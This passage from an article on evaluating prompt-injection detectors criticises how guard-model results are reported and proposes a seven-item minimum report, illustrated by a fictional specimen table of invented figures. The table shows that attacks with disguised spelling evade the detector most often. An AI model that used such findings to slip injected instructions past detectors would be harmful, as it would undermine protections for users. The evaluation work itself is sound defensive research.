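Without a common rule, developers choose what to report. Shire and Kim found that the model cards for two of the injection detectors they tested, ProtectAI's and DeBERTa-PI, give results on private test sets that outsiders can't check and that may change. Meta reports aggregate safety classification results for Prompt Guard 2, but no separate injection results at a controlled threshold.

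The card for a newer guard model, *DARWIN Guard*, is more informative because it shows both kinds of error. It charts the share of harmful prompts caught on each benchmark against the share of benign prompts allowed. However, a single benchmark can mix several attack categories.

Other comparisons prioritize one side of the trade-off. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 models on 79,331 texts and treats the detection rate as the critical metric because missing harmful content is, in its view, the greater risk. That may be true for some products, but ranking classifiers by detection rate is unreliable because a program that flags every text would come first.

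Reports often also omit measures of uncertainty. HiveTrace warns that its leaderboard gives neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes, so small differences in rank may mean nothing. A column of sample sizes would be more useful than the warning.

Many of these comparisons also come from companies with a product to sell. White Circle released CircleGuardBench together with two guard models of its own and reports that they beat those of several competitors. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 systems, comes from a vendor whose own products lead most categories. This makes it more important that outsiders can recalculate the results, though it doesn't prove the results wrong.

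### A minimum report

The problems above suggest seven things that every report should contain. Several are also in the ten-item checklist at the end of the CASCADE audit, which notes that developers could supply them from data they already have.

1. **Counts.** For each category, give the number of attacks and how many the classifier flagged, passed, referred to a person or left without a verdict. If the cases come from templates, give the number of templates too.
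2. **Intervals.** Give a confidence interval for every rate and name the method.
3. **Threshold.** State the threshold, how the tester chose it and on which texts. It should be the same for every category.
4. **Benign texts.** Describe where they came from and give a separate false-positive rate for each kind, with ordinary texts apart from those that resemble attacks.
5. **Exclusions.** List every group of cases that the tester removed, with the reason, and state how missing verdicts count.
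6. **Source of the cases.** State who wrote and labelled them, how many are altered copies of others and how many appear in the classifier's training data, if anyone knows. Add the score of a simple rule that looks only at length or wrapper.
7. **Versions and dates.** Identify the classifier, its settings, the suite and the day of the test. For a general language model, include the prompt and the program that turns its replies into verdicts.

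BELLS-O shows why the last item matters. When Waibl and colleagues repeated their tests after about six months, ThinkGuard's detection rate on direct requests had risen by 9.0 points, mainly because their software read its replies differently. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on the same requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the vendor had updated the product.

The suite needs a version for the same reason. Shire and Kim publish a checksum for each test file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A tester can also publish the checksum of a private test set without revealing the cases, and later prove that the cases have not changed.

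#### A specimen with invented figures

The following report is fictional. Detector X, version 3.2, screens email for an AI assistant. An independent laboratory tested it once, on 14 September 2026, with version 1.1 of its suite. For every category, the laboratory used a threshold of 0.62, the score that 1% of 5,000 ordinary office emails had exceeded.

Four security specialists wrote 200 attacks and 200 benign twins for each category, without templates. Three other people labelled the texts, and the laboratory replaced 12 pairs on which the labellers disagreed. The developer searched its training data and found no copies of the texts. A rule based only on length classified 51% of the texts correctly. The 2,000 ordinary emails in the last row are separate from those used to set the threshold.

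The detector gave a verdict on every benign text. An attack without a verdict after ten seconds counts as missed, because the product then delivers the email. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Category (invented figures) | Attacks flagged | Attacks passed | No verdict | Detection rate | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open order | 190 | 8 | 2 | 95% (91–97%) | 5 of 200: 2.5% (1–6%) |
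| False authority | 176 | 19 | 5 | 88% (83–92%) | 42 of 200: 21% (16–27%) |
| Quotation | 182 | 17 | 1 | 91% (86–94%) | 150 of 200: 75% (69–80%) |
| Disguised spelling | 54 | 108 | 38 | 27% (21–34%) | 3 of 200: 1.5% (0.5–4%) |
| Ordinary emails | – | – | – | – | 22 of 2,000: 1.1% (0.7–1.7%) |

Readers who disagree with the laboratory's choices can recalculate the rates from the table. An operator that holds back emails without a verdict would stop 92 of the 200 attacks with disguised spelling, or 46%. An operator that expects nine open orders for every attack with disguised spelling can estimate an overall detection rate of 88%.
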